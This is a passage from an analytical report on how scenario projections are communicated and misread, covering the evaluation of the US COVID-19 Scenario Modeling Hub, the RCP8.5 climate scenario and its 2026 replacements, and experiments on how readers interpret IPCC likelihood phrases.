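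Here the most reassuring number was reported without its condition, whereas in the British episodes it was the most alarming one, but journalists were not solely responsible. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist who helps run the hub, told NPR that the scenario with vaccination and no variant was the most likely, and described the variant scenario as very hypothetical. He also warned that new variants could bring cases "roaring back", but NPR's article gave no probability for that. Alpha had become dominant in the United States in April and Delta in June, so a third variant within six months was not a remote possibility.

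Omicron became dominant in late December, and that winter the country recorded its largest wave of cases. Even readers who had studied the variant column would have been poorly prepared, because the hypothetical variant did not evade immunity and produced only a slow, moderate rise. Cases had already started rising in November, before Omicron, while the reassuring scenario's middle projection was still falling, although the rise was largely within the published range.

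To guard against misreading, the hub's website showed ranges without a central line unless visitors changed the settings. But according to Loo and colleagues, the hub did not issue press releases, and its members spoke to journalists only when asked. A headline for each round that stated the scenarios' conditions would have given editors something accurate to copy.

### Scoring a conditional projection

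When a projection misses, either the scenario's assumptions did not come true or the model was wrong about their consequences. Howerton and colleagues, most of them members of the hub, tried to separate these causes in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They examined 14 of the 16 rounds produced between February 2021 and November 2022, leaving out a practice round and one that Omicron made obsolete before publication.

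The evaluators first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened. In most rounds, the scenarios included a low and a high value for each of two factors, such as vaccine uptake, and the evaluators checked whether the true value fell between them. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They could not assess nine others, often because nobody had measured how far people complied with restrictions or how well later variants evaded immunity.

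This test is lenient. Round 9 passed it on childhood vaccination because actual uptake, 26% by March, fell between the scenarios' two assumptions, no vaccination and uptake of more than 50%. Anyone relying on the scenarios that included childhood vaccination would have expected about twice the actual uptake.

New variants were the biggest problem for the assumptions, invalidating them in half of the published rounds. Unanticipated variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16 weeks). Many of the projections ran for six months or longer, so by their last weeks the variant they modeled had often been replaced.

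The evaluators then assessed how well the models did when the assumptions were roughly right. They excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over and, for the remaining weeks, kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the original material.

The evaluation used two measures. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the published interval, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. But a model with very wide intervals could achieve high coverage, so the evaluation also used a score that penalises width. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome missed it, and lower is better. If 210 people die in a week, a model with an interval of 100 to 200 scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, and a model with an interval of 50 to 250 scores 200. If 150 people die, the narrower interval scores 100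 and the wider one still scores 200. The full score combines 11 intervals of different widths with the error of the median.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's score ÷ score for assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score ÷ score for four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

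The most important result for anyone presenting projections is that single models were overconfident. Outcomes fell outside a typical team's 95% interval more than half the time, even after the evaluators removed the weeks and scenarios with the worst assumptions. Combining the models corrected much of this overconfidence, but about one outcome in five still fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval, instead of the expected one in twenty. The ensemble was also more reliable than any single model, ranking among the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons.

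The ensemble clearly beat the assumption that current levels would continue, but it did worse than forecasts made four weeks before each date. The comparison with forecasts is partly unfair to the hub, because someone planning in September for February cannot wait for a forecast made in January. But it also favors the hub, because the evaluators chose the best scenario in hindsight, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

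The ensemble was weakest at detecting increases, when hospitals most need a warning. It correctly classified numbers as rising, flat or falling in 43% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing, but it detected only 24% of increases.

The evaluators also found that the scenarios closest to events had produced the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the hub was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons, as the evaluators put it, presumably because errors in the assumptions and errors in the models cancelled out. A projection that matches events is therefore weak evidence for a model until someone has also checked the assumptions.

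### Delta, Omicron and waning immunity

The worst results came in Rounds 6 and 7, in the summer of 2021. The teams knew about Delta, and their assumptions about how easily it spread were consistent with most later estimates, but they still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people becoming less cautious during the early-summer lull. The teams did at least warn that cases were likely to surge again.

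Round 13, in March 2022, failed in a similar way. Its assumptions about how long immunity lasts agreed with later research, but some models were extremely sensitive to exactly how immunity faded, and the teams' results diverged widely. Round 7's scenarios set vaccine uptake too low, but the other assumptions the evaluators could check in these three rounds held up. The errors therefore probably came more from the models than from the scenarios.

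The first Omicron rounds were the hub's best. It published Round 11 on 31 December 2021 and an update 11 days later, and for cases and hospital admissions these projections did better than the four-week forecasts. The teams had early data from South Africa, and behaviour stayed fairly stable over the three months the projections covered. The hub was evidently much better at projecting the effects of a variant already spreading abroad than at allowing for one not yet detected.

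Every round from Round 13 onwards included scenarios with a new variant that evaded immunity. The evaluators treated these rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data on how well the real variants evaded immunity, so that judgment is weaker evidence of success than it appears.

### What officials did with the projections

According to Loo and colleagues, the CDC's vaccine advisers used Round 9 as evidence when they recommended vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 in November 2021. The following summer, Round 14 projected that offering a new booster to all adults, instead of only those 50 and over, would reduce hospital admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%. The advisers recommended boosters for a broad age range. The same round supported a White House effort to get manufacturers to deliver the boosters in September instead of November, and the hub ran Round 15 to examine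 the timing.

These accounts come from the hub's own members, who have an interest in showing that their work mattered. The accounts are plausible, because the rounds addressed specific decisions and the advisers saw the results before making them, but they do not show that the advisers would have decided differently without the results.

In each of these decisions, officials relied on the difference between two policies, which Howerton and colleagues did not try to score. The difference could be roughly right even if both totals were wrong, since an error that affects both equally cancels out. But for childhood vaccination, uptake was about half the assumed level and the vaccine worked less well against Omicron, so the real benefit may have been smaller than projected. Borchering and colleagues still expect there was some benefit. To estimate it better, the teams would have to rerun their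 models with the actual variant and uptake, once with childhood vaccination and once without.

### Influenza and later work

The hub began modeling influenza in August 2022, after two winters of much lower spread than usual had left people with less immunity. Its scenarios combined higher or lower protection from vaccines with higher or lower existing immunity. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*, an account of the CDC's influenza work, reports that the first round pointed to more hospital admissions than in recent seasons. In the scenarios with lower immunity, the peak could plausibly match those of the larger seasons before the pandemic.

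The hub later moved to longer periods for COVID-19. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes six two-year scenarios, released in June 2023, that varied booster policy and how quickly the virus evaded immunity. According to the *Preface* to a journal supplement on the project, by June 2024 the hub had completed 18 rounds on COVID-19, four on influenza and one on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. The work had drawn on 30 models.

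Hub organisers have since developed shared software, the hubverse, so that a new group can start more quickly in the next emergency. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next public health emergency.

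## RCP8.5, the high-emissions climate scenario

Climate researchers keep their scenarios for a decade or so, whereas the COVID-19 hub replaced its scenarios every two or three months. A misleading label for a climate scenario therefore has much longer to spread. The best-known climate scenario, RCP8.5, describes a century of fast-growing coal use without any climate policy. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers came to call it "business as usual". In April 2026, the scientists who design such scenarios called emissions that high "implausible", and a few weeks later the US president announced that the projections had been wrong.

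### From coal to degrees

A climate projection is the result of a chain of calculations. Researchers start with assumptions about population, income and technology. An energy model uses these to calculate how much coal, oil and gas would be burned, and the resulting emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other gases. Researchers then work out how much of each gas stays in the air after oceans and plants have absorbed their share. This determines the radiative forcing, the extra energy that the gases trap, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Finally, a climate model calculates how much the forcing warms the planet.

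RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Some people mistake it for a temperature, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) note in *Factcheck*. Doubling the CO2 in the air adds roughly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by about 3°C, so a lasting 8.5 watts would lead to more than 6°C. Warming by 2100 would be lower because oceans take centuries to warm fully. For 2081–2100, the IPCC's 2013 report projected 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4°C, where the IPCC uses "likely" to mean at least a two-in-three chance.

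Very different societies can produce the same forcing. RCP8.5 assumed a large population with slowly growing incomes and only modest improvements in energy efficiency. Its 2017 successor, SSP5-8.5, assumed low population growth and fast-rising incomes, according to *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*.

The designers also worked backwards, choosing the forcing levels first (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5) and then looking for energy futures that would reach them. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, recalls in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that they did this because the energy modellers had no time in 2007 to build new scenarios from scratch. The energy modellers instead gave the climate modellers pathways that represented the existing literature and promised matching accounts of society later. Those accounts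 were ready about ten years afterwards.

### Why climate modellers want a strong signal

According to Schmidt, climate modellers basically need a low, a middle and a high pathway, and how society reaches each one is secondary to them. They want the high one partly because a stronger signal is easier to distinguish from the climate's random variation. If a region's rainfall varies by 10% from decade to decade by chance, a 5% change caused by greenhouse gases is hard to detect in a single simulation, but a 15% change stands out. Averaging several simulations reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so a signal one third as strong takes nine times as many runs to detect equally well. Each run of a full climate model uses a great deal of computing time.

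A high scenario also produces conditions that milder ones never reach. For its 2021 report, the IPCC averaged the models' results at the point where each passed 2, 3 or 4°C of warming. Schmidt says only SSP5-8.5 took enough models to 3 and 4°C. Much of what researchers learn about a world 3°C warmer holds whether that warming arrives in 2070 or 2130, so those findings don't depend on the scenario being likely.

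Schmidt's other example is less convincing. Even under RCP8.5, no model of Greenland's ice sheet simulated melting as fast as the actual rate, so he suggests that an unrealistically high forcing might give a more realistic result. It might, but only because the error in the forcing happened to cancel out the error in the models, as errors sometimes did in the COVID-19 projections.

Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar and probably the most persistent critic of RCP8.5, commented under Schmidt's article that extreme exploratory scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses. He objects to people having treated RCP8.5 as the expected future.

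### How a high case became "business as usual"

When its designers published RCP8.5 in 2011, they placed it at around the 90th percentile of the baselines in the scientific literature. Roughly nine in ten baselines therefore had lower forcing, even though most of them also assumed no climate policy, rather than the continuation of existing policies. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the RCP project, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that".

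Climate modellers received four pathways, of which only RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy. They did not receive the other no-policy baselines, so anyone who wanted to show what would happen without action had to use RCP8.5, and it came to be treated as the only no-policy future rather than one of many. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. They point out that, with other assumptions about society, emissions without climate policy could be as low as in RCP4.5.

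The phrase "business as usual" made things worse because it has two meanings. To a modeller it can mean that the scenario contains no climate policy, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 study of experiments on coral reefs, introduced RCP8.5 as a "'business-as-usual' scenario based on the absence of future efforts to reduce emissions". That is defensible in the modeller's sense, but a reader who knows only the everyday sense will take it as a forecast for the reefs.

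Senior scientists were still defending the business-as-usual label for RCP8.5 in 2021, when the criticism of it was already well known. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wrote that year that describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place "remains 100% accurate". By then many countries had climate policies, so a pathway without any no longer represented business as usual.

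The percentile was also easy to misread. It describes a collection of published scenarios. If a research group publishes ten versions of a high-coal future, the 90th percentile rises, but that future becomes no more likely. The ten-million-member study likewise notes that the scenarios were not designed to be equally probable, so a place in the top tenth does not mean a 10% chance.

Schmidt admits that the misuse went well beyond academic papers. Consultants and banks have treated climate projections as predictions, and adaptation planners have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely outcome.

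### The dispute over coal and cumulative emissions

The first sustained criticism was of RCP8.5's assumption that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100, some of it turned into liquid fuel for vehicles as oil ran out. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, traced this to a 1997 theory called learning by extracting, which nobody had tested against data. Coal reserves include only what miners can profitably extract with current technology. The theory assumes that miners get better with experience, so more and more of the coal known or believed to be in the ground becomes worth mining, and an energy model that relies on the theory almost never runs out of coal.

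In a related paper, quoted in BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017), Ritchie and Dowlatabadi described the result as "a virtually unlimited backstop supply". They also noted that high baselines had influenced official estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars that governments attribute to each tonne emitted. If the baseline is too high, that figure will tend to be too high as well. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) had already argued that nobody should use a vast expansion of coal as a business-as-usual assumption.

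Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2020, asking their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off, whereas on Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's coal argument it had been unrealistic from the beginning. This difference came up again in 2026.

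A few months later, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also argued that, of the four pathways, RCP8.5 was the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure because warming depends much more on the total than on emissions in any single year. Woodwell Climate Research Center announced the paper under the headline *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, which described the same scenario as both a worst case and a best match.

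However, it is hard to tell pathways apart by their cumulative emissions over only 15 years. If emissions grow by 1% a year in one scenario and stay flat in another, the first total is only 7% larger after 15 years, but 66% larger after 95. Critics also found that RCP8.5 had overestimated emissions from fossil fuels and underestimated those from cleared land, and that the two errors cancelled out. Among the newer scenarios, mid-range ones fitted the same data better than SSP5-8.5. Schwalm and his co-authors answered that climate models omit some natural sources of carbon, such as thawing soils, so a high pathway was still the safest guide to risk up to 2050. That is a reasonable argument for planning cautiously, but it is not evidence that people will emit that much.

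Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, extended their criticism beyond RCP8.5 itself, describing its continued use as a failure of self-correction in science. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, compared the result to giving someone who is planning a picnic on Earth a technically excellent weather forecast for Mars. The comparison suits studies that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future, but not the studies of a 3°C world, which would be useful on any pathway that reaches 3°C.

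The IPCC's report that year shows how hard it was for readers to find a correction. Its first chapter said that the report attached no likelihood to its scenarios, but a few pages later it said that the likelihood of high-emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 "is considered low".

### The 2026 scenarios

The replacements are for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments to compare their results. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 were no longer plausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends.

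The design came out with placeholder numbers, and the final emissions data followed on 1 September. The table uses the final data and takes its warming estimates from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

| Scenario | What governments do | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back current policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
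| High-to-Low | Follow High until mid-century, then reach net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Follow Medium until 2040, then reach net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Low | Aim to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Overshoot 1.5°C, then remove huge amounts of CO2 | 384 | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.5°C |
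| Very Low | Cut emissions as fast as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

SSP5-8.5 included about 7,600 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions over the same period, twice as much as the new High scenario. When Hausfather ran it through the same simple climate model, it produced warming of about 4.6°C. The low end has also moved. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C in mid-century before falling, because emissions did not drop after 2020 as the older low scenarios had assumed. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that this was bad news overall.

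The warming figures are still provisional. The full climate models began their runs in spring 2026, and the first results should appear later in the year. Estimates for the High scenario so far range from 3.2 to 3.5°C, depending on the version of the data and the settings of the simple model. A reporter who compared two of these estimates could easily mistake the difference for a revision.

The new scenario set avoids several earlier communication problems. Its names describe emissions in ordinary words, and it no longer includes a scenario without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium should not be considered the most likely scenario.

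The scenario designers still decline to give probabilities because researchers disagree about the methods, as they did in 2001. Yet calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is a judgement about probability. The designers define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible" likelihood, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. British officials were similarly vague when they excluded "very unlikely" events from their worst cases. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that RCP8.5 was so easy to misunderstand because users were left to judge the likelihoods themselves. Her concern is justified for High and Medium, which look equally likely in a table. Even a rough statement that High is much less likely than Medium would help, and the designers come close to this by saying they expect the scenarios at either end to be less likely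 than those in between.

### Why emissions and warming need separate ranges

A scenario specifies emissions but not how strongly the climate will respond to them. For the placeholder version of the Medium scenario, Hausfather, Peters and Forster give a median warming of 2.8°C in 2100, with a 5 to 95% range of 2.1 to 3.7°C. They ran a simple climate model 841 times with the same emissions, each time using a different but defensible combination of values for how much the planet warms per unit of forcing and how much CO2 the oceans and land absorb. In the final version, the median is 2.9°C and the range is 2.2 to 3.9°C.

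The update also shows that CO2 emissions alone do not determine warming. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) calculated that cumulative fossil emissions in the Medium scenario fell by about 18% between the placeholder and the final version, from 3,098 to 2,528 billion tonnes. Median warming still rose slightly. This may be partly because Hausfather updated the record of past volcanic eruptions, which raised all his warming figures by 0.03 to 0.05°C. Methane, air pollution and land use also affect warming.

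Hausfather's list of highlights gives warming of 1.6 to 3.3°C across the seven scenarios, which is the range of their medians. With uncertainty about the climate included, the values in the table range from 1.1 to 4.4°C. A headline that the worst case is now 3.3°C would therefore leave out about half of the possible outcomes in the High scenario. Even the Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100, and about a 25% chance by 2150 if emissions continue.

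The two ranges serve different purposes. A city planning sea defences cannot control global emissions or how the climate responds to them, so it needs to allow for uncertainty in both. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, told Dutch readers in *New Global Climate Scenarios* that the upper and lower bounds of their national climate scenarios still held, even though the top of the global set had changed.

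A government deciding whether to keep its climate policies should compare High with Medium. Their medians differ by 0.4°C, and the range is 1.7°C wide. Most of that width reflects the climate's response, which would be the same under either policy. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, both scenarios will be hotter than their medians, but High will still be hotter than Medium. An official who saw only two overlapping bars on a chart might wrongly conclude that the choice made no clear difference.

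### The president's post

Pielke reported the change on 29 April and called RCP8.5 officially dead in the headline. On 16 May, Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had confessed that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Pielke believed the post came from his reporting, but said the president "didn't get everything right".

McSweeney and colleagues assume that Trump meant the IPCC, but the IPCC had not admitted anything. It does not produce scenarios, and the paper came from researchers working under another UN-backed body, the World Climate Research Programme. The New York Post said that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, although the designers had held three rounds of review, one of them public. The Post Millennial claimed in a headline that the UN had admitted that extreme predictions were implausible. Science Feedback,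 a fact-checking site, found other websites writing of "climate change lies" and "junk science".

The post also mistook a projection for a forecast, as reports of Ferguson's supposed retraction had in 2020. The new High scenario still reaches a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre, about 20 years later than RCP8.5 by Schmidt's estimate. Most of the coverage that McSweeney and colleagues describe also focused on the top of the range, although staying below 1.5°C throughout the century was no longer considered achievable in the paper on the new scenarios.

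But the critics had a better case here than against Ferguson, whose figures for a country with and without a lockdown had appeared together from the first day. Respected scientists had described RCP8.5 with a label that most people would understand as a prediction, and as a prediction it was wrong. Anyone who had read for years that the world was heading for RCP8.5 could reasonably take its removal as a retraction. A White House order from May 2025 had made the criticism more accurately, stating that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

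Some corrections repeated the original mistake in a milder form. One campaign suggests responding to the claim that *The IPCC has indicated extreme climate scenarios are no longer plausible* by saying that the coal use in RCP8.5 "no longer reflects the most plausible future pathways". This implies that it once did, which the scenario's designers deny.

### How much of the change is progress

Several scientists presented the end of RCP8.5 as a success for climate policy. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had not been an implausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". In the decade before RCP8.5 was published, global emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued rapid growth did not seem absurd.

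In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke compares the scenario to a projection of his son's height. His son grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28. He stopped at six foot two, and it would be silly to credit the doctor's advice about a balanced diet for that. Pielke argues that we should judge a scenario by the evidence available when it was written. By that standard, RCP8.5 was implausible from the start, because it required several times the world's proven coal reserves. It also assumed that solar power would improve more slowly than before, although its cost had been falling for decades.

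Hausfather, Peters and Forster write that the tripling of emissions by 2100 in RCP8.5 may never have been particularly plausible, but that a doubling was possible. They therefore reject the simplest measure of progress, the difference of about 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario. They start instead from the average of the baselines in a large database that the IPCC used for its last assessment, which leads to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. Subtracting the Medium scenario's 2.8°C leaves 0.7°C as the effect of better policy and technology. On this estimate, about 1°C of the apparent improvement comes from starting with a scenario that was too high.

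Hausfather and colleagues' estimate of progress is much better than 1.7°C, but it depends heavily on their 3.5°C baseline. Progress would be 0.4°C if the true baseline was 3.2°C, and 1.2°C if it was 4°C. An average of published scenarios has the same weakness as a percentile, because neither accounts for how likely each scenario is. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the true baseline. They think theirs may be slightly low, because the database includes scenarios from after 2011 that already allowed for some cheaper clean energy.

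Pielke's criticism, by contrast, suggests that 0.7°C may overstate the progress. He says that all the RCP and SSP scenarios relied on the same return to coal. If most of the baselines in the database did too, their average is too high. The best evidence against a much lower figure is two baseline estimates published before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, 3.5°C from the International Energy Agency and 3.6°C from the research group Climate Action Tracker. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for policies in force has since fallen to 2.6°C, a drop of 1°C. These estimates may share some assumptions about coal with the database, so they are not entirely independent evidence.

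The two sides also disagree about what should count as progress. Pielke treats cheap solar power as the continuation of a fifty-year trend that any good scenario would have included. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments helped to create the trend, through American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Both can be right, because costs fell partly as a result of government support, even though a careful forecaster in 2011 would have expected much of the fall. The figure of 0.7°C combines the effects of policy and technology, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Paris agreement or any other single measure.

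Whatever its exact size, the improvement also depends on governments keeping their present policies, as the Medium scenario assumes. In the High scenario they abandon those policies, and median warming in 2100 is 3.3°C, only 0.2°C below the baseline average from which Hausfather and colleagues measure progress.

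## How readers and policymakers understand words, numbers and charts

The IPCC's 2021 report called the likelihood of high-emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5 "low", a word that isn't on the IPCC's own scale of likelihood. Readers had to guess whether it meant one chance in four or one in a thousand. Psychologists have tested the words that are on the scale and found that most readers misinterpret them. There is less research on how officials read forecasts and charts, and only some of it measures understanding.

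### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's likelihood scale ties seven phrases to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means a chance above 99%, "very likely" above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. When the IPCC wrote in 2007 that hot extremes and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, it meant a chance above 90%. Some ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

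The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well supported a finding is. Authors consider the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how much experts and studies agree. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* reproduces an example from a US government climate report that used similar terms. The report assigned "very high confidence" to the finding that extreme heat and heavy rain were increasing in most continental regions, but gave no probability.

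Confidence can be high when likelihood is not. For example, anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. According to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, the IPCC generally states a likelihood only when its confidence is high. The paper argues for using "more likely than not" more often because courts use that standard. It also treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", and acknowledges that having two scales may cause confusion. If specialists translate one scale into the other, ministers probably will too.

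Neither scale covers the probability of a scenario. The US report also called it "virtually certain", with high confidence, that extreme high temperatures would increase as the world warms. The likelihood applies only if the world does warm, and the confidence describes the evidence for the link. Similarly, the IPCC's "likely" range for warming under RCP8.5 has at least a 66% chance of containing the actual warming if emissions follow RCP8.5. If that pathway had a 5% chance, the chance that the world follows it and warms by an amount within the range could be as low as 3.3% (0.05 × 0.66), one-twentieth of the 66% that a reader might infer from "likely" alone.

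### What readers make of "very likely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

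The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's own range printed next to the word in the sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range within the IPCC's.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
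| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence did not include a numerical range, the typical volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Answers also varied widely, and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The table of definitions helped only slightly, but printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

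Some of the test sentences were hard to follow. The researchers reworded four of them to get enough examples of each phrase, and one read that it was "very unlikely" that hot extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives might have given a high number for that reason alone. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, so the wording probably explains little of the result.

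*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later, larger study of about 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages. Each person read eight IPCC sentences containing the same four phrases. A randomly chosen group could consult the IPCC's table, and the rest saw the range beside each phrase. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. With the table alone, only about 19% of estimates for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely" fell within the IPCC's ranges. Printing the range beside the phrase roughly doubled both shares, to 37% and 32%.

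Salon's *How scientists are inadvertently creating climate deniers* (2014) reported that members of the public gave "very likely" an average of 62%. That is far below the Illinois median of 86%, but the respondents were different, and a few very low answers pull down a mean much more than a median. Part of the pull towards the middle also occurs because the scale stops at 100%, so someone who misunderstands a phrase that means 95% can be 95 points too low but only five points too high. This asymmetry does not affect the comparison between the two groups, which is the stronger evidence.

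News reports overstated that comparison. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* said that 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC intended, and that the figure rose to 40% "when people were given the numerical probabilities". But both groups had the numbers. The group that scored 27% had them in a separate table, as readers of an IPCC report do, so the experiment shows how much the placement of the numbers matters.

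A test of the American intelligence community's scale of probability words supports the same conclusion. When the probability range appeared in brackets after the word, 66% of readers' interpretations agreed with the official definition, compared with 32% when they had no guidance. Putting the definitions in a pop-up or behind a link did not substantially improve agreement.

### Whether to change the definitions

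The IPCC could also redefine its phrases to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked more than 300 Americans for the lowest, highest and best probability for each phrase, presented without a surrounding sentence. They used the answers to calculate how well each probability fitted each phrase, and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases at the point where one began to fit better than the other. Under the resulting definitions, "very likely" means 75 to 100% and "likely" means 40 to 75%.

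Between 45 and 50% of British and Australian readers' estimates for the IPCC's sentences fell within these new ranges, compared with 25 to 27% within the IPCC's own. But a 25-point range will contain more answers than a 10-point range, however people understand the words. Ho and colleagues also did not test whether readers given the new definitions understood the sentences better. Under those definitions, a scientist who was 95% sure would no longer be able to use "very likely" to rule out 80%. Printing the range avoids this problem, and Budescu suggests letting authors narrow it when they know more. In the Illinois experiment, people shown narrower ranges gave narrower answers.

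The European Food Safety Authority, which uses an adapted version of the IPCC's scale, says in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the research literature unanimously criticises using words alone. IPCC authors were divided when the multi-country study came out in 2014. Verma, Howgego and Padma quoted one who thought the panel should consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misread a word have no reason to object to it.

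### Probability words among professionals

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) cites a review that found that research on communicating probability in general also consisted mostly of small studies of students or self-selected volunteers. There is less evidence on professionals, but it suggests that expertise does not remove the problem.

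The Institute of Medicine describes a survey that asked senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant when applied to a substance causing cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland read "likely" as 50% or less, and that one thought it meant 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A forecaster may well consider a 10% chance of an avalanche high because avalanches can kill. A modeller who calls a catastrophic scenario "likely" might similarly be using the word to convey how much attention the scenario deserves.

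Intelligence agencies have their own scales, and these conflict. In the versions that Ho and colleagues compared, "very likely" meant 80 to 95% to the US National Intelligence Council and 75 to 85% to British Defence Intelligence. The two agencies disagreed on every phrase. Experiments with 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts produced definitions that the analysts followed more closely than either official scale.

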